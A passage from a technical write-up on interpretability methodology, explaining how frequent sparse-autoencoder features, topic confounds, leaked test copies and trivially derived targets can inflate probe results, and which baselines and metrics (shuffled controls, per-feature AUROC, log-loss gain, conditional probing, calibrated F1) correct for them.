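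The film review feature, with a rate of 0.87, shows why one threshold isn't enough. A cutoff of 0.9 would keep it and a cutoff of 0.8 would remove it, even though it carries little information about sentiment. Reporting results at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 covers the definitions of universal, common and dense features. It also prevents a researcher from choosing whichever threshold makes the probe look best.

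A very low threshold removes too much. Features with moderate rates have the most room for predictive fit, since the covariance can be as large as $p(1-p)$. In the modified example, the 20 features with a rate of 0.3 could contribute up to 4.2 hits of predictive fit per input, nearly a quarter of the maximum of 18.0. A researcher who looked only at the last row would think that a probe that predicted exactly those features had learned nothing. Even a feature with a rate of 0.95 can be informative on the few inputs where it is absent.

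### Chance overlap between two sets

Frequent features also affect studies that compare two sets of features, such as those that matter to a probe and those in a circuit. A circuit is a part of a model that, according to the researchers' tests, produces a particular behaviour. To judge whether the two sets overlap heavily, researchers need to know how much overlap to expect by chance.

The usual calculation assumes that every feature is equally likely to be chosen, so two random sets of $k$ features from a dictionary of $m$ share $k^2/m$ features on average. For sets of 50 from 1,000 features, that is 2.5. But in the running example, the true supports of two different inputs share an average of $\sum_j p_j^2 = 30.41$ features, about 12 times as many.

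The difference comes from the variation in firing rates. If $k$ is the average number of active features,

$$\sum_j p_j^2 = \frac{k^2}{m} + m\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the rates across the dictionary. The uniform calculation is therefore correct only when every feature has the same rate, and otherwise it is always too low.

Many papers report the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either. For the running example, the chance level is $2.5/97.5$, or 0.026, under the uniform assumption and $30.41/69.59$, or 0.437, for real supports. A similarity of 0.40 would be about 16 times the chance level under the uniform assumption but below the chance level for real supports.

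If two methods each give a set of features for every input, the researcher can use the first shuffled control described earlier, comparing one method's set for an input with the other method's set for a different input. If each method gives only one set for the whole dataset, there are no per-input sets to shuffle, so the researcher can instead draw random features with similar firing rates or apply the same method to an unrelated target.

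### Published overlaps between probe features and circuit features

Hanna and Mueller compared a circuit with a probe on the ambiguous sentences. The circuit contains features that affect which grammatical reading Pythia-70M, a small language model, follows when it continues a sentence. The probe, a small nonlinear network, predicts the grammatical relation between two words. In each layer, they took as many of the probe's most important features as the circuit had and measured recall, the share of the circuit's features that were among them. Recall was 0.6 to 0.8 at the embeddings, the model's input vectors, and 0.35 to 0.45 in layers 3 and 4.

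They give the expected recall for random features as "very near 0", which is correct for draws from all 32,768 features in a dictionary. But their importance score multiplies a feature's activation by its estimated effect, so a feature that is inactive on these sentences scores zero. Both sets can therefore contain only active features. Suppose 200 features in a layer are active somewhere in the sentences and 20 of them are in the circuit. Twenty random draws from the active features would have an expected recall of 0.10, compared with 0.0006 for draws from the whole dictionary. The recall expected by chance would be even higher if the same few features had large activations on every sentence.

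This matters most at the embeddings, where the features mostly detect single words and short sentences built on a template use only a limited set of words. The overlap in layers 3 and 4 is better evidence that the probe and the circuit use the same grammatical information, because the features there include detectors for subjects and objects. But Hanna and Mueller report that some features in their circuits fire on almost all text. Scoring the features for an unrelated probe on the same sentences would show how much overlap to expect from such features.

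An overlap near zero is easier to interpret, since no correction for chance could make it look large. Hanna and Mueller compared two circuits in Gemma-2-2B, one for continuing the ambiguous sentences and one for answering questions about them. Shared features made up 0 percent of the total for one sentence pattern and 0.2 percent for another, so the two circuits evidently had few features in common that fire on all text.

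The uniform assumption is less of a problem in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). It ranks the 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligns with a probe for true statements and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to the feature.

| Features taken from each ranking | In both | Expected by chance |
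|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

The last column is $k^2/16{,}384$, which assumes uniform random sets. Neither ranking multiplies by the feature's activation, so a frequent feature has no automatic advantage. The sensitivity ranking's correlation with average activation is only 0.07.

Both rankings also depend on how well a feature's direction aligns with another vector. This is true of the sensitivity score because a feature affects the model by adding its direction to the residual stream. Features whose directions matter to many computations could therefore rank highly on both measures for reasons unrelated to truth. Ranking the features by their alignment with probes for other concepts would test this. But Tiwari and colleagues emphasise how small the overlap is, at 11 to 14 percent, so their conclusion would be stronger if the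 overlap expected by chance were higher than they assume.

They also selected features with a method that does depend on activation. It learns a weight for each feature so that the weighted contributions add up to the probe's score. Only 3 of its top 16 features are also in the top 16 by alignment. The sum has no separate constant term, so an always-active feature can be selected because it supplies the average score, even if it doesn't help distinguish true statements from false ones. Estimates of chance overlap for this set should therefore account for firing rates.

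Palit and colleagues instead compare against a random feature. They report that the features most useful for predicting a probe's score appear 6 to 21 times as often across prompts, and they interpret this as a stable core that the model uses to represent the concept. In the running example, however, the average feature has a rate of 0.05, so a universal feature appears 20 times as often, yet it represents nothing specific to any input. Selecting useful features also favours frequent ones, because a regression on 100 prompts can learn little about a feature present in only one or two.

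Another of their results is better controlled. One feature appears for 71 prompts that require several steps of reasoning and for none that require only recalling a fact. A feature active on most inputs would have appeared in both groups.

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues also compare the features that contribute to the probe's score with those that contribute to the model's next token. They give the average number of features in each group but no chance level. They also test the groups by removing them from the model. The Jaccard similarities below follow from their counts for Gemma-2-2B.

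| Concept | Probe only | Next token only | Both | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 190 | 347 | 166 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 203 | 394 | 174 | 0.23 |
| Reasoning | 130 | 539 | 195 | 0.23 |
| Truthfulness | 168 | 297 | 190 | 0.29 |

In another of their comparisons, the feature sets for truthfulness and reasoning share fewer than about 40 features per prompt at any layer. A feature that appeared in every set would be among those 40, so universal features probably account for less than a quarter of the 166 to 195 features in the "both" column. The rest could still reflect the prompt more than the concept, because both sets come from the same text and strongly active features are likely to contribute to many targets. Tracing the contributions to a random direction on the same prompt would be a suitable baseline.

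Baker and Li's overlaps show how to check a uniform baseline using the data, though they don't involve a circuit. Their variational autoencoder adds random noise to the features before selecting 256 of them. Baker and Li processed the same token twice and compared the two selections. The Jaccard similarity was 0.075 to 0.29, depending on the model, compared with 0.067 for uniform random sets.

If these models used features as unevenly as the plain autoencoder, selections for unrelated tokens would have a similarity of about 0.28 or more. Two selections for the same token must, on average, share at least as many features as selections for different tokens. A similarity of 0.075 corresponds to about 36 shared features, only slightly above the 32 expected under the uniform assumption, so the model with that similarity must use its features fairly evenly. A similarity of 0.29 corresponds to about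 115 shared features, and uneven firing rates could account for much or all of the excess over 32. Uneven firing rates wouldn't weaken Baker and Li's conclusion that noise disrupts the selection, since a higher chance level would leave even less real agreement between the two passes.

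## Cases the tests misjudge, and measures that help

A probe that has learned only what each text is about can still beat the constant predictor, pass a shuffled control and have high residual recall. Another probe can fail all three tests despite having useful information about the features. The table below gives results for four probes, each on a different variant of the running example. The "other inputs" column is the first shuffled control, which scores the probe's lists against the supports of other inputs.

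| What the probe knows | Recall | Constant predictor | Other inputs | Residual recall | Constant predictor's residual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | 0.682 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.206 | 0.021 |
| When a frequent feature may be absent | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Ten rare features | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| A tenth of the specific features, on near-identical prompts | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.100 | 0.002 |

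### A probe that reads only the topic

Suppose each input belongs to one of ten equally common topics, and its 20 specific features come from a set of 97 that only its topic uses. Each specific feature still has an overall firing rate of 0.0206, so the constant predictor's recall is still 0.608. A probe that detects the topic can raise recall by always predicting the same 20 of that topic's 97 features. Each of these is active on 20/97 of the topic's inputs, so on average 4.12 of the 20 predictions are correct instead of 0.41, and recall rises to 0.682.

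This probe passes all three tests. Its skill is 0.19, more than twice that of the earlier trained probe with 32 hits. Its lists get 3.71 fewer hits on other inputs than on their own inputs, and its residual recall is ten times the constant predictor's.

A shuffle within topics gives a different result. The researcher scores each list against another input on the same topic, and the probe gets the same 34.12 hits as before. The ordinary shuffle and the shuffle within topics together split predictive fit into two exact parts:

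$$\mathrm{Cov}(B_j,A_j) = E\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(B_j,A_j \mid \text{topic})\bigr] + \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(E[B_j \mid \text{topic}],\,E[A_j \mid \text{topic}]\bigr)$$

Summed over features, the first term is 15.88 hits for a perfect probe and zero for the topic probe. The second term is 3.71 hits for both probes. In small groups, the researcher should never pair a list with its own support, because with five inputs per topic, for example, those pairs would add a fifth of the probe's real lead to the control.

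The topic can reasonably be counted as information about the input or excluded, depending on the claim. It varies from input to input, a constant predictor cannot use it, and the probe has to extract it from the activations. An engineer who wants the right features in memory therefore has no reason to discount those 3.71 hits. There is a case for excluding the topic when the claim is that "the activations at a paragraph break specify what the next paragraph will say", because any other paragraph on the same topic would have produced the same list, and a topic classifier with ten stored lists would do as well. A researcher should report the two parts separately and say which part the claim depends on.

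The difference can be large in practice. Several studies train probes to predict, early in a language model's reasoning, whether its answer will be correct. Here each problem corresponds to a topic, and each attempt corresponds to an input. These studies usually report AUROC, the ranking score introduced earlier, on which a constant answer gets 0.5. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) closely reconstructed one published probe that reads the first four tokens of an attempt. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. An estimate of each problem's difficulty, made without using the attempt, scored 0.873 on 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1.

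*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) finds the same pattern for AI agents. A predictor given only each task's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.9454 overall and exactly 0.5 within tasks. A predictor given the first five turns of a run reached only 0.5428 within tasks. But grouping does not always explain a high score. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares three detectors of false answers on two sets of questions. On one set, restricting the comparison to answers to the same question lowered the score of one detector, HARP, noticeably more than the scores of the other two. On the other set, the restriction barely changed any of the three scores.

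### A probe that knows when a frequent feature is absent

Now suppose that the 30 universal features each fire on 95 percent of inputs instead of all of them. For each feature, the probe correctly gives a probability of 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and 1 on the rest. The feature therefore fails to fire only on inputs where the probe gives 0.5, and it fires on half of those.

None of this affects the tests. A probability of 0.5 is still far above the 0.0206 of the specific features, so the probe predicts all 30 features on every input, as the constant predictor does. The two have identical recall, the shuffle changes nothing, and residual recall excludes these features.

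A probe that could identify absent features with certainty would drop them from its list. This would free an average of 1.5 places, but filling them with rare features would add only 0.03 hits. The shuffled control would detect this ability better than a comparison with the constant predictor, because the lists would lose 1.43 hits when scored against other inputs, where they would omit the wrong features. Detecting less certain information requires a measure that uses the probe's scores directly, such as AUROC. The first probe's AUROC is 0.97 for each of the 30 features.

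### A probe that predicts a few rare features well

A third probe predicts ten of the 970 specific features perfectly, but its predictions carry no information about the other 960. Each of the ten is active on about 2 percent of inputs, so together they add only 0.20 hits to the constant predictor's 30.41. With 1,000 test inputs, this gain is about ten standard deviations above the shuffled control, so it is not due to chance. But it is 1 percent of the possible predictive fit, so a researcher could easily dismiss it.

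Scoring each feature separately shows that the probe has an AUROC of 1 for ten features and 0.5, which is chance, for the rest. The average is 0.505, barely above chance, so the researcher has to look at the individual scores.

Individual scores are noisy for rare features. With 1,000 test inputs, each specific feature has about 21 active examples, and the AUROC of a feature that the probe cannot predict has a standard deviation of 0.064. The best of 960 such features would score around 0.70 by chance. With 100 active examples, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.03. *Steering LLMs?* requires at least 50 occurrences of a label before matching it to a feature, because its scores varied too much with fewer.

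Collecting extra examples of a rare feature for the test set reduces this noise without biasing AUROC, provided the added examples are typical. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* trains probes on as few as one positive example but tests them on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With one to ten positives, training on all the available negatives, rather than discarding some to balance the classes, raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on honesty detection. The paper also reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. When a feature is rare, a balanced test understates the share of detections that would be false alarms in ordinary use. If the feature is active on 2 percent of ordinary inputs, a 1 percent false-positive rate means about 10 false alarms for at most 21 correct detections.

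### Near-identical prompts

In the last variant, the researcher builds every prompt from one template. Of the 50 features active on each prompt, 48 are the same every time, and the other two come from the remaining 952. As in the running example, the probe finds all the constant features and a tenth of the others. Its recall rises from 0.64 to 0.96, while its lead over the constant predictor shrinks from 1.59 hits to 0.20. Skill and residual recall hardly change, at about 0.10 each, so both correct for the larger share of constant features.

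The dataset also determines which information counts as predictive. Suppose 18 of the 48 constant features occur only with this template. In a mixed dataset where a tenth of the prompts use the template, a probe that only recognised it would gain $18 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 1.62$ hits of predictive fit, about as much as the trained probe has in the running example. If every prompt uses the template, naming the same 18 features contributes only marginal fit. Likewise, the topic probe's skill of 0.19 falls to zero if the researcher tests it on a single topic, because a constant predictor for that topic also scores 0.682.

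Both verdicts are correct, because a firing rate is always relative to a dataset. The remedy is to name the dataset and, where possible, to report results on both a broad collection and the narrow one of interest. A unit's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset, as it did for the film-review feature. *Steering LLMs?* cites earlier work that found the same for a neuron.

### Pooled and per-feature AUROC

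Researchers compute AUROC over many features in different ways, some of which reward marginal fit. *Multilabel Consensus Classification* (2013) describes the pooled version, often called micro-AUROC, which ranks all input-label pairs together. In the running example, the constant predictor scores 0.80 on this version, the same as it did earlier when features were ranked within each input. In the earlier variant with 20 moderately common features, it scores 0.86.

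The per-feature version, macro-AUROC, ranks the inputs separately for each feature and averages the results. The constant predictor gets 0.5, as it would on any single yes-or-no task. Features that are always active drop out, because there are no inputs where they are inactive to compare against, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold for universality. *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lipton, Elkan and colleagues, 2015) makes the same distinction for a network that predicts 128 diagnoses from the records of children in intensive care. A classifier that ignores the patient gets 0.5 on the per-label version but can exceed 0.5 on the pooled one by ranking common diagnoses above rare ones.

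The figures here use the more common convention of half credit for ties. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Macro-AUC in Multi-label Learning* (2023) uses a definition that gives no credit for ties, under which a constant predictor would score 0.

Per-feature AUROC doesn't solve the topic problem, and in fact makes it look worse. Bulut splits AUROC by whether the two inputs in each comparison come from the same group:

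$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of comparisons within a group. For a specific feature in the topic example, only 8 percent of comparisons between an active and an inactive input are within a topic. The topic probe scores 0.5 on these and 1 on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.96. A researcher who saw only that figure would think the probe nearly perfect. If the dataset has one input per group, $\lambda$ is zero and researchers cannot tell from the data whether the probe reads anything more than the group.

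Group rates can also distort the within-group score. If a feature's firing rate in a topic is estimated from all of the topic's test inputs except the one being scored, the estimate is slightly lower when the feature is active on that input. Within the topic, this ranks every active input below every inactive one, giving an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5. Estimating the rates from the training data avoids this.

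Shuffling the test labels adds little to a per-feature AUROC. *PARALLAX* (2026), which examines hallucination detectors, scores each fitted probe on 30 shuffles of the test labels and takes an average near 0.50 as a sign that class imbalance doesn't explain the result. But the expected average is 0.50 for any fixed set of scores, so a probe can fail this check only by chance. Retraining on shuffled labels is more informative because it can detect leaks between training and test data. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) does this 1,000 times for a classifier that predicts which features will reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. It also reports the classifier's gain over firing rate alone, from 0.610 to 0.869. The comparison with firing rate is needed because the examples being ranked are features, so firing rate can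 predict the label even within one ranking.

A high per-feature AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall either. Adding a constant to all of one feature's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but can put the feature on every input's list or remove it from all of them. *A Unified View of Multi-Label Performance Measures* (2016) similarly proves that ranking the inputs correctly for every label optimises macro-AUROC, while ranking the labels correctly for every input optimises a different set of measures.

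### Log-loss gain over firing rates

Log loss is sensitive to the probe's actual probabilities as well as their order. The firing-rate baseline gives feature $j$ the probability $p_j$ on every input. Measured in bits, its average loss is

$$H(p_j) = -p_j\log_2 p_j - (1-p_j)\log_2(1-p_j)$$

when the rates in the training and test data agree. The log-loss gain is this figure minus the probe's average loss on the same inputs. It is zero for a probe that has learned only the firing rates.

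For a feature with a rate of 0.95, the baseline's loss is 0.286 bits. The probe that detects when such a feature may be absent has a loss of 0.100 bits, so it gains 0.186 bits per feature, or 5.6 bits per input over all 30. The probe with ten rare features gains 0.145 bits on each of those ten, which is the baseline's entire loss on each, and nothing on the other features.

This gain estimates what Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, or usable information. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as linear probes, and define

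$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest expected log loss any predictor in the family can achieve without the input, and the second is the lowest with it. For a logistic probe and one feature, the first term is $H(p_j)$. For a family based on linear regression, the same definition gives $R^2$ times the variance of the target. Log-loss gain and $R^2$ are therefore both zero when the input does not improve on the best prediction made without it.

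The choice of probe family matters because a probe can only use information in a form it can read. An encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but almost none of it is usable without the key. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about activations that encode information in a highly nonlinear way.

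Xu and colleagues require every family of predictors to include some that ignore the input. If a predictor in the family gives certain probabilities for one input, another must give those same probabilities for every input. A linear probe without a constant term fails this requirement, since setting its weights to zero gives a probability of 0.5 instead of the firing rate. When the requirement is met, usable information cannot be negative, but a trained probe's measured gain still can be, because training may not find the best predictor in the family. The gain can also be negative on a single input, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets as a case where the model would have done better to ignore the input.

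Log loss penalises overconfidence heavily. A probe that gives an inactive feature a probability of 0.999 loses 10 bits on that one prediction. A probe trained with a loss reweighted to balance the classes gives a probability of 0.5 to a feature it cannot predict. This loses 1 bit per prediction, whereas predicting the feature's firing rate would lose an average of 0.145 bits. Before computing the gain, the researcher should therefore refit each feature's constant on validation data with the unweighted loss.

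Adding up the gains over features can also be misleading. The topic probe gains 69 of the baseline's 141 bits per input if it predicts each feature at its firing rate within the topic. But knowing which of ten equally likely topics an input has provides only 3.3 bits. The sum is larger because it counts the same information once for each feature the topic helps predict.

### Conditional probing

To find out what the activations add to the topic, a researcher can give the topic to both the probe and the baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose this for any baseline $B$. They train one probe on the baseline together with the activations $\phi(X)$ and another on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the activations. The result is the difference in performance:

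$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

With log loss as the measure, this estimates the usable information beyond $B$. If $B$ consists of ten indicators, one per topic, every feature gets a separate constant for each topic, so activations that reveal only the topic add nothing.

The more common method subtracts the baseline's score from the score of a probe trained on the activations alone. That difference can be near zero or negative when the baseline and the activations contain different information. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of activations that encode a word's part of speech only when it is ambiguous without context. Such activations would score below a word lookup, even though they contain the information the lookup lacks.

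*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer is correct. It reports an AUROC of 0.683 for the activations alone and 0.681 for a baseline that uses the model's output probabilities and features of the question. Using both together improves on the baseline by about 0.05, a gain that subtracting one score from the other would miss. Bulut ran a similar test with early signals from a model's reasoning and found an increase from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95 percent interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test did not establish an effect or rule out a moderate one.

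Conditioning can change conclusions about where a model stores information. Hewitt and colleagues probed two layers of ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. Subtracting the word embeddings' score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning on the embeddings gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss in the second layer was therefore information that the embeddings already contained.

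### Correcting F1 for the base rate

A feature's F1 score depends strongly on its firing rate $p$. Predicting that the feature always fires gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.974 at a rate of 0.95 and 0.040 at a rate of 0.0206. An average F1 over features therefore reflects both the probe's ability and the distribution of firing rates.

The choice of F1 average also matters. Micro-F1 pools the counts from all labels, while macro-F1 averages the labels' separate F1 scores. When label frequencies are very uneven, a model can do badly on rare labels and still have a reasonably good micro-F1, according to *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011). Macro-F1 can reward a classifier for predicting a rare label it has no information about. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that such a classifier maximises macro-F1 by predicting the label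 for every input, but maximises micro-F1 by never predicting it.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, correct for the rate by reweighting the false positives. If the true rate is $\pi$ and the researcher chooses a reference rate $\pi_0$, the calibrated score is

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count true positives, false positives and false negatives. This is approximately the F1 that the same probe would have if the feature fired at the rate $\pi_0$. In a simulation with two overlapping groups, Siblini and colleagues reduced the share of positives from 0.5 to 0.001. Ordinary F1 changed greatly even though the classifier was the best possible one throughout, while the calibrated score stayed nearly constant.

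Always answering yes still gives a calibrated F1 above zero, but the score is the same for every feature, $2\pi_0/(1+\pi_0)$. At a reference rate of $\pi_0 = 0.5$ this is 0.67, so a calibrated F1 of 0.67 may be no better than a constant answer. The reference rate should suit the task. Siblini and colleagues recommend a value near the true rate to preserve the character of the original measure, since 0.5 gives false positives very little weight when positives are rare. *Steering LLMs?* uses the tags that people give their own forum posts as labels, and chose 0.001 after tuning. It suggests that a low reference rate worked better partly because it favours features that fire mainly on a post's central topics.

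Calibration cannot make two datasets equivalent. It assumes that they contain the same kinds of active and inactive examples and differ only in how many of each they have. A dataset of near-identical prompts breaks this assumption because its inactive examples resemble the active ones much more closely than they would in a mixed collection.

### A case with known features

A sparse autoencoder's features are learned, so nobody knows how well they match the features the model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating artificial activation vectors with 768 dimensions. Each vector is the sum of an average of 34 known feature directions from a set of 16,384. Logistic probes, one trained for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, have a mean AUROC of 0.9999 and a mean F1 of 0.974. The learned features of the best type of sparse autoencoder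 they tested reach about 0.88 when each is used to detect the true feature it most resembles.

Marginal fit cannot explain the F1 of 0.974 here, although always predicting yes would give the same score on a feature with a firing rate of 0.95. At most 34 of the 4,096 features can be active at once, so their average firing rate is at most 0.0083, and always predicting yes would give a mean F1 below 0.02. The mean accuracy of 0.9998 is less informative, since always predicting no would give at least 0.991.

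Probes that read only a group can't explain the result either. Nearly all of these features can fire only when a more general "parent" feature is active, so the parent is like a topic. At most one of a parent's four children is active at once, so the precision of a probe that detected only the parent would average at most about 0.25, even though its AUROC might be high. The real probes have a mean precision of 0.980.

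Even this F1 depends on the firing rate. At a rate of 0.0083, a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968 imply false alarms on about 0.017 percent of inactive inputs. If the feature were ten times rarer and the probe had the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would fall to 0.83 and F1 to 0.89.

The benchmark is an easy case for linear probes. Its features are linear directions by construction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train on 1.6 million activations, or about 2,000 per dimension, compared with roughly 20 per dimension for Ma and Rui's Gemma-3-27B probes. No feature in the benchmark has a base firing probability above 0.4, so it contains no universal features and doesn't test how well the measures work when such features dominate recall. The toolkit lets researchers change the firing rates. Adding features that fire on 95 percent of inputs would show which measures can identify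 a probe that detects when those features are absent.

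## What a probe that passes does not show

A probe that beats the constant predictor and the shuffled controls has some predictive fit. Researchers usually want to conclude more than this, namely that the language model represents the information and uses it. That conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The probe's lead does not come from training inputs that reappear, almost unchanged, in the test set.
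2. The labels are not a simple function of the activations that the probe reads.
3. A predictor that reads only the text would do worse.
4. A network with random weights would not give the same lead.
5. The model's output depends on what the probe reads.

The first premise is enough for an engineer who wants to load features in advance. A claim about the model also requires the other premises, which shuffling labels can't establish.

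### Copies in the test set, and memorisation

Suppose 8 percent of the test inputs in the running example have a near-copy in the training set, such as the same question with one word changed, and each near-copy has the same active features as the original. The memorising probe would get 50 hits on those test inputs and 30.41 on the rest, for an average of 31.98, almost the same as the trained probe's 32.

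Retraining on shuffled labels can detect some leaks, such as test labels influencing the researcher's choice of settings, but it does not detect this one. After the shuffle, the training copy has the features of an unrelated input, so looking it up gives only about 30.41 hits, and the 1.57 memorised hits still look like predictive fit.

The usual remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all versions of an input on the same side of the train-test divide. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a language model's written reasoning, cut the text off there and had the model continue. They trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether it would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. One question could produce up to 15 continuations, so they divided the data into five parts by question and tested on each part in turn. Ignoring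 the question when splitting changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, so having the same question on both sides mattered little here. But their probes read only 128 numbers per continuation, compressed from 10,752, which left less room to memorise than a full activation vector would.

Memorising an input is different from memorising what usually goes with a word, which does carry over to new text. Researchers disagree about whether to penalise the second kind. Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity, described earlier, because a probe with high accuracy may have learned the task itself instead of reading it from the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject that distinction. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$:

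$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the representation is known. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label, and the best probe gives the tightest one. Choosing a weaker probe because it memorises less only loosens the bound.

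They also object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising words, although learning words is part of knowing a language.

Hewitt and Liang supported selectivity with two examples. A small nonlinear probe often mislabelled words ending in "-s" as plural proper nouns. It also found no advantage for the second layer of ELMo over plain word vectors, although a more selective linear probe did. Pimentel and colleagues reply that both errors call for a better probe, and that the linear result shows only that the information is more accessible in ELMo. This is a significant concession, because many users of simple probes want to measure accessibility, which mutual information ignores. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction, mentioning the usable information of Xu and colleagues as a possible existing definition.

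A grouped split is compatible with either position, since it removes copied inputs without penalising a probe for learning about words. If the claim extends to words absent from the training data, the researcher should also group by word. A control task can't replace this second grouping, because it measures only how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels.

### Targets computed from the probe's own input

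Suppose the features come from the same layer and token position as the activation vector $x$ that the probe reads. In a standard autoencoder, feature $j$ is active when entry $j$ of $W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}$ is positive. The probe's score, $w_j^Tx + b_j$, has the same form. A probe with the encoder's weights would therefore give positive scores to exactly the active features, and its recall would be 1 at any cutoff at least as large as the number of active features. The same weights would also give a recall of 1 at these cutoffs for a TopK autoencoder.

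A trained probe with a recall of 0.95 on this task has approximately recovered a matrix that the researcher already had. The 0.05 shortfall from perfect recall comes from how the probe was trained, for example on too few examples, and is not evidence about the language model.

The problem is less obvious when the target only partly depends on the vector the probe reads. For example, a probe at a paragraph break may have to predict features pooled over the next paragraph. If the pool includes the break, some of the targets are features of the probe's own input. Predicting a later layer's features raises a similar problem, because the residual stream carries the earlier vector forward. This carryover may partly explain the high $R^2$ values that Szablewski and Masiak found over short distances.

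A suitable baseline applies the later layer's encoder directly to the earlier vector, without training a probe. If this baseline got 46 hits in the running example and a trained probe got 47, predicting what the layers in between changed would have added only one hit.

Labels can also depend on text that the model has already processed. Jia and Mu first labelled many continuations with a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. In one dataset, the rule sometimes matched such words in the inserted error, which is where the probes read the activations. A probe was 99.9 percent accurate on these labels. When a language model assigned the labels instead, the same type of probe on the same activations was 75.0 percent accurate. Always guessing the most common class would have been about 67 percent accurate.

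Jia and Mu attribute the drop to labels that depended on the type of inserted error. Grouping by question couldn't have prevented this, because the same types of error occur across many questions. The new labels are imperfect too. On 198 hand-labelled continuations, a probe for ignored errors was right 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for always answering "ignored".

A trivial target looks like an excellent result in a shuffle test. A probe with the encoder's own weights gets 50 hits on the real pairing and 30.41 on shuffled pairings, which is the largest possible lead. The researcher should choose a target from another layer or from later text, and report the untrained encoder's score wherever the encoder can be applied to the probe's input.

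### What the text alone predicts

A bag-of-words baseline counts how often each word occurs in the text so far and ignores word order. The researcher trains a classifier on these counts to predict the same features as the probe. If the text contains "goalkeeper" and "penalty", the classifier can predict that the next paragraph will have features about football without using a language model.

A model's activations are a fixed function of its input text, so they can't contain more information about a label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues show that they contain exactly as much if no two inputs produce the same activations. A probe that beats a bag of words therefore shows that the model has made information easier to extract, or that the word counts discarded information that was in the text.

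Pimentel and colleagues measured how much information two simple baselines already provide. One gives each word its own vector, learned only from the task's training data. The other uses fastText vectors, learned from a large collection of text. Neither accounts for the surrounding words. The table gives, in bits, the uncertainty that remains for English when a probe reads each type of input.

| Label | No input | Word identity | fastText | BERT |
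|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Grammatical relation | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The first column is the marginal baseline, which uses only the label frequencies. Over that baseline, BERT gains 3.38 bits on parts of speech, but fastText gains 3.22 bits, or 95 percent as much. For grammatical relations, which depend more on context, fastText gains 86 percent as much as BERT.

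The result also depends on the quality of the baseline. BERT's advantage on parts of speech is 0.41 bits over word identity but only 0.16 over fastText. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the study's 11 languages. Its negative gains in the others must come from imperfect probes, because BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as the word does.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that a stronger baseline removed much of an apparent gain, although their baselines read activations instead of text. They compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on ordinary activations. When both read only the last token, the feature probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6 percent. When the ordinary probes could also read all the tokens, with learned weights for each, the feature probes' share of wins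 fell to 8.7 percent, so more than half of their apparent wins had depended on only the feature probes using all the tokens. A bag of words should likewise cover all the text the model has read, even if the probe reads only one position.

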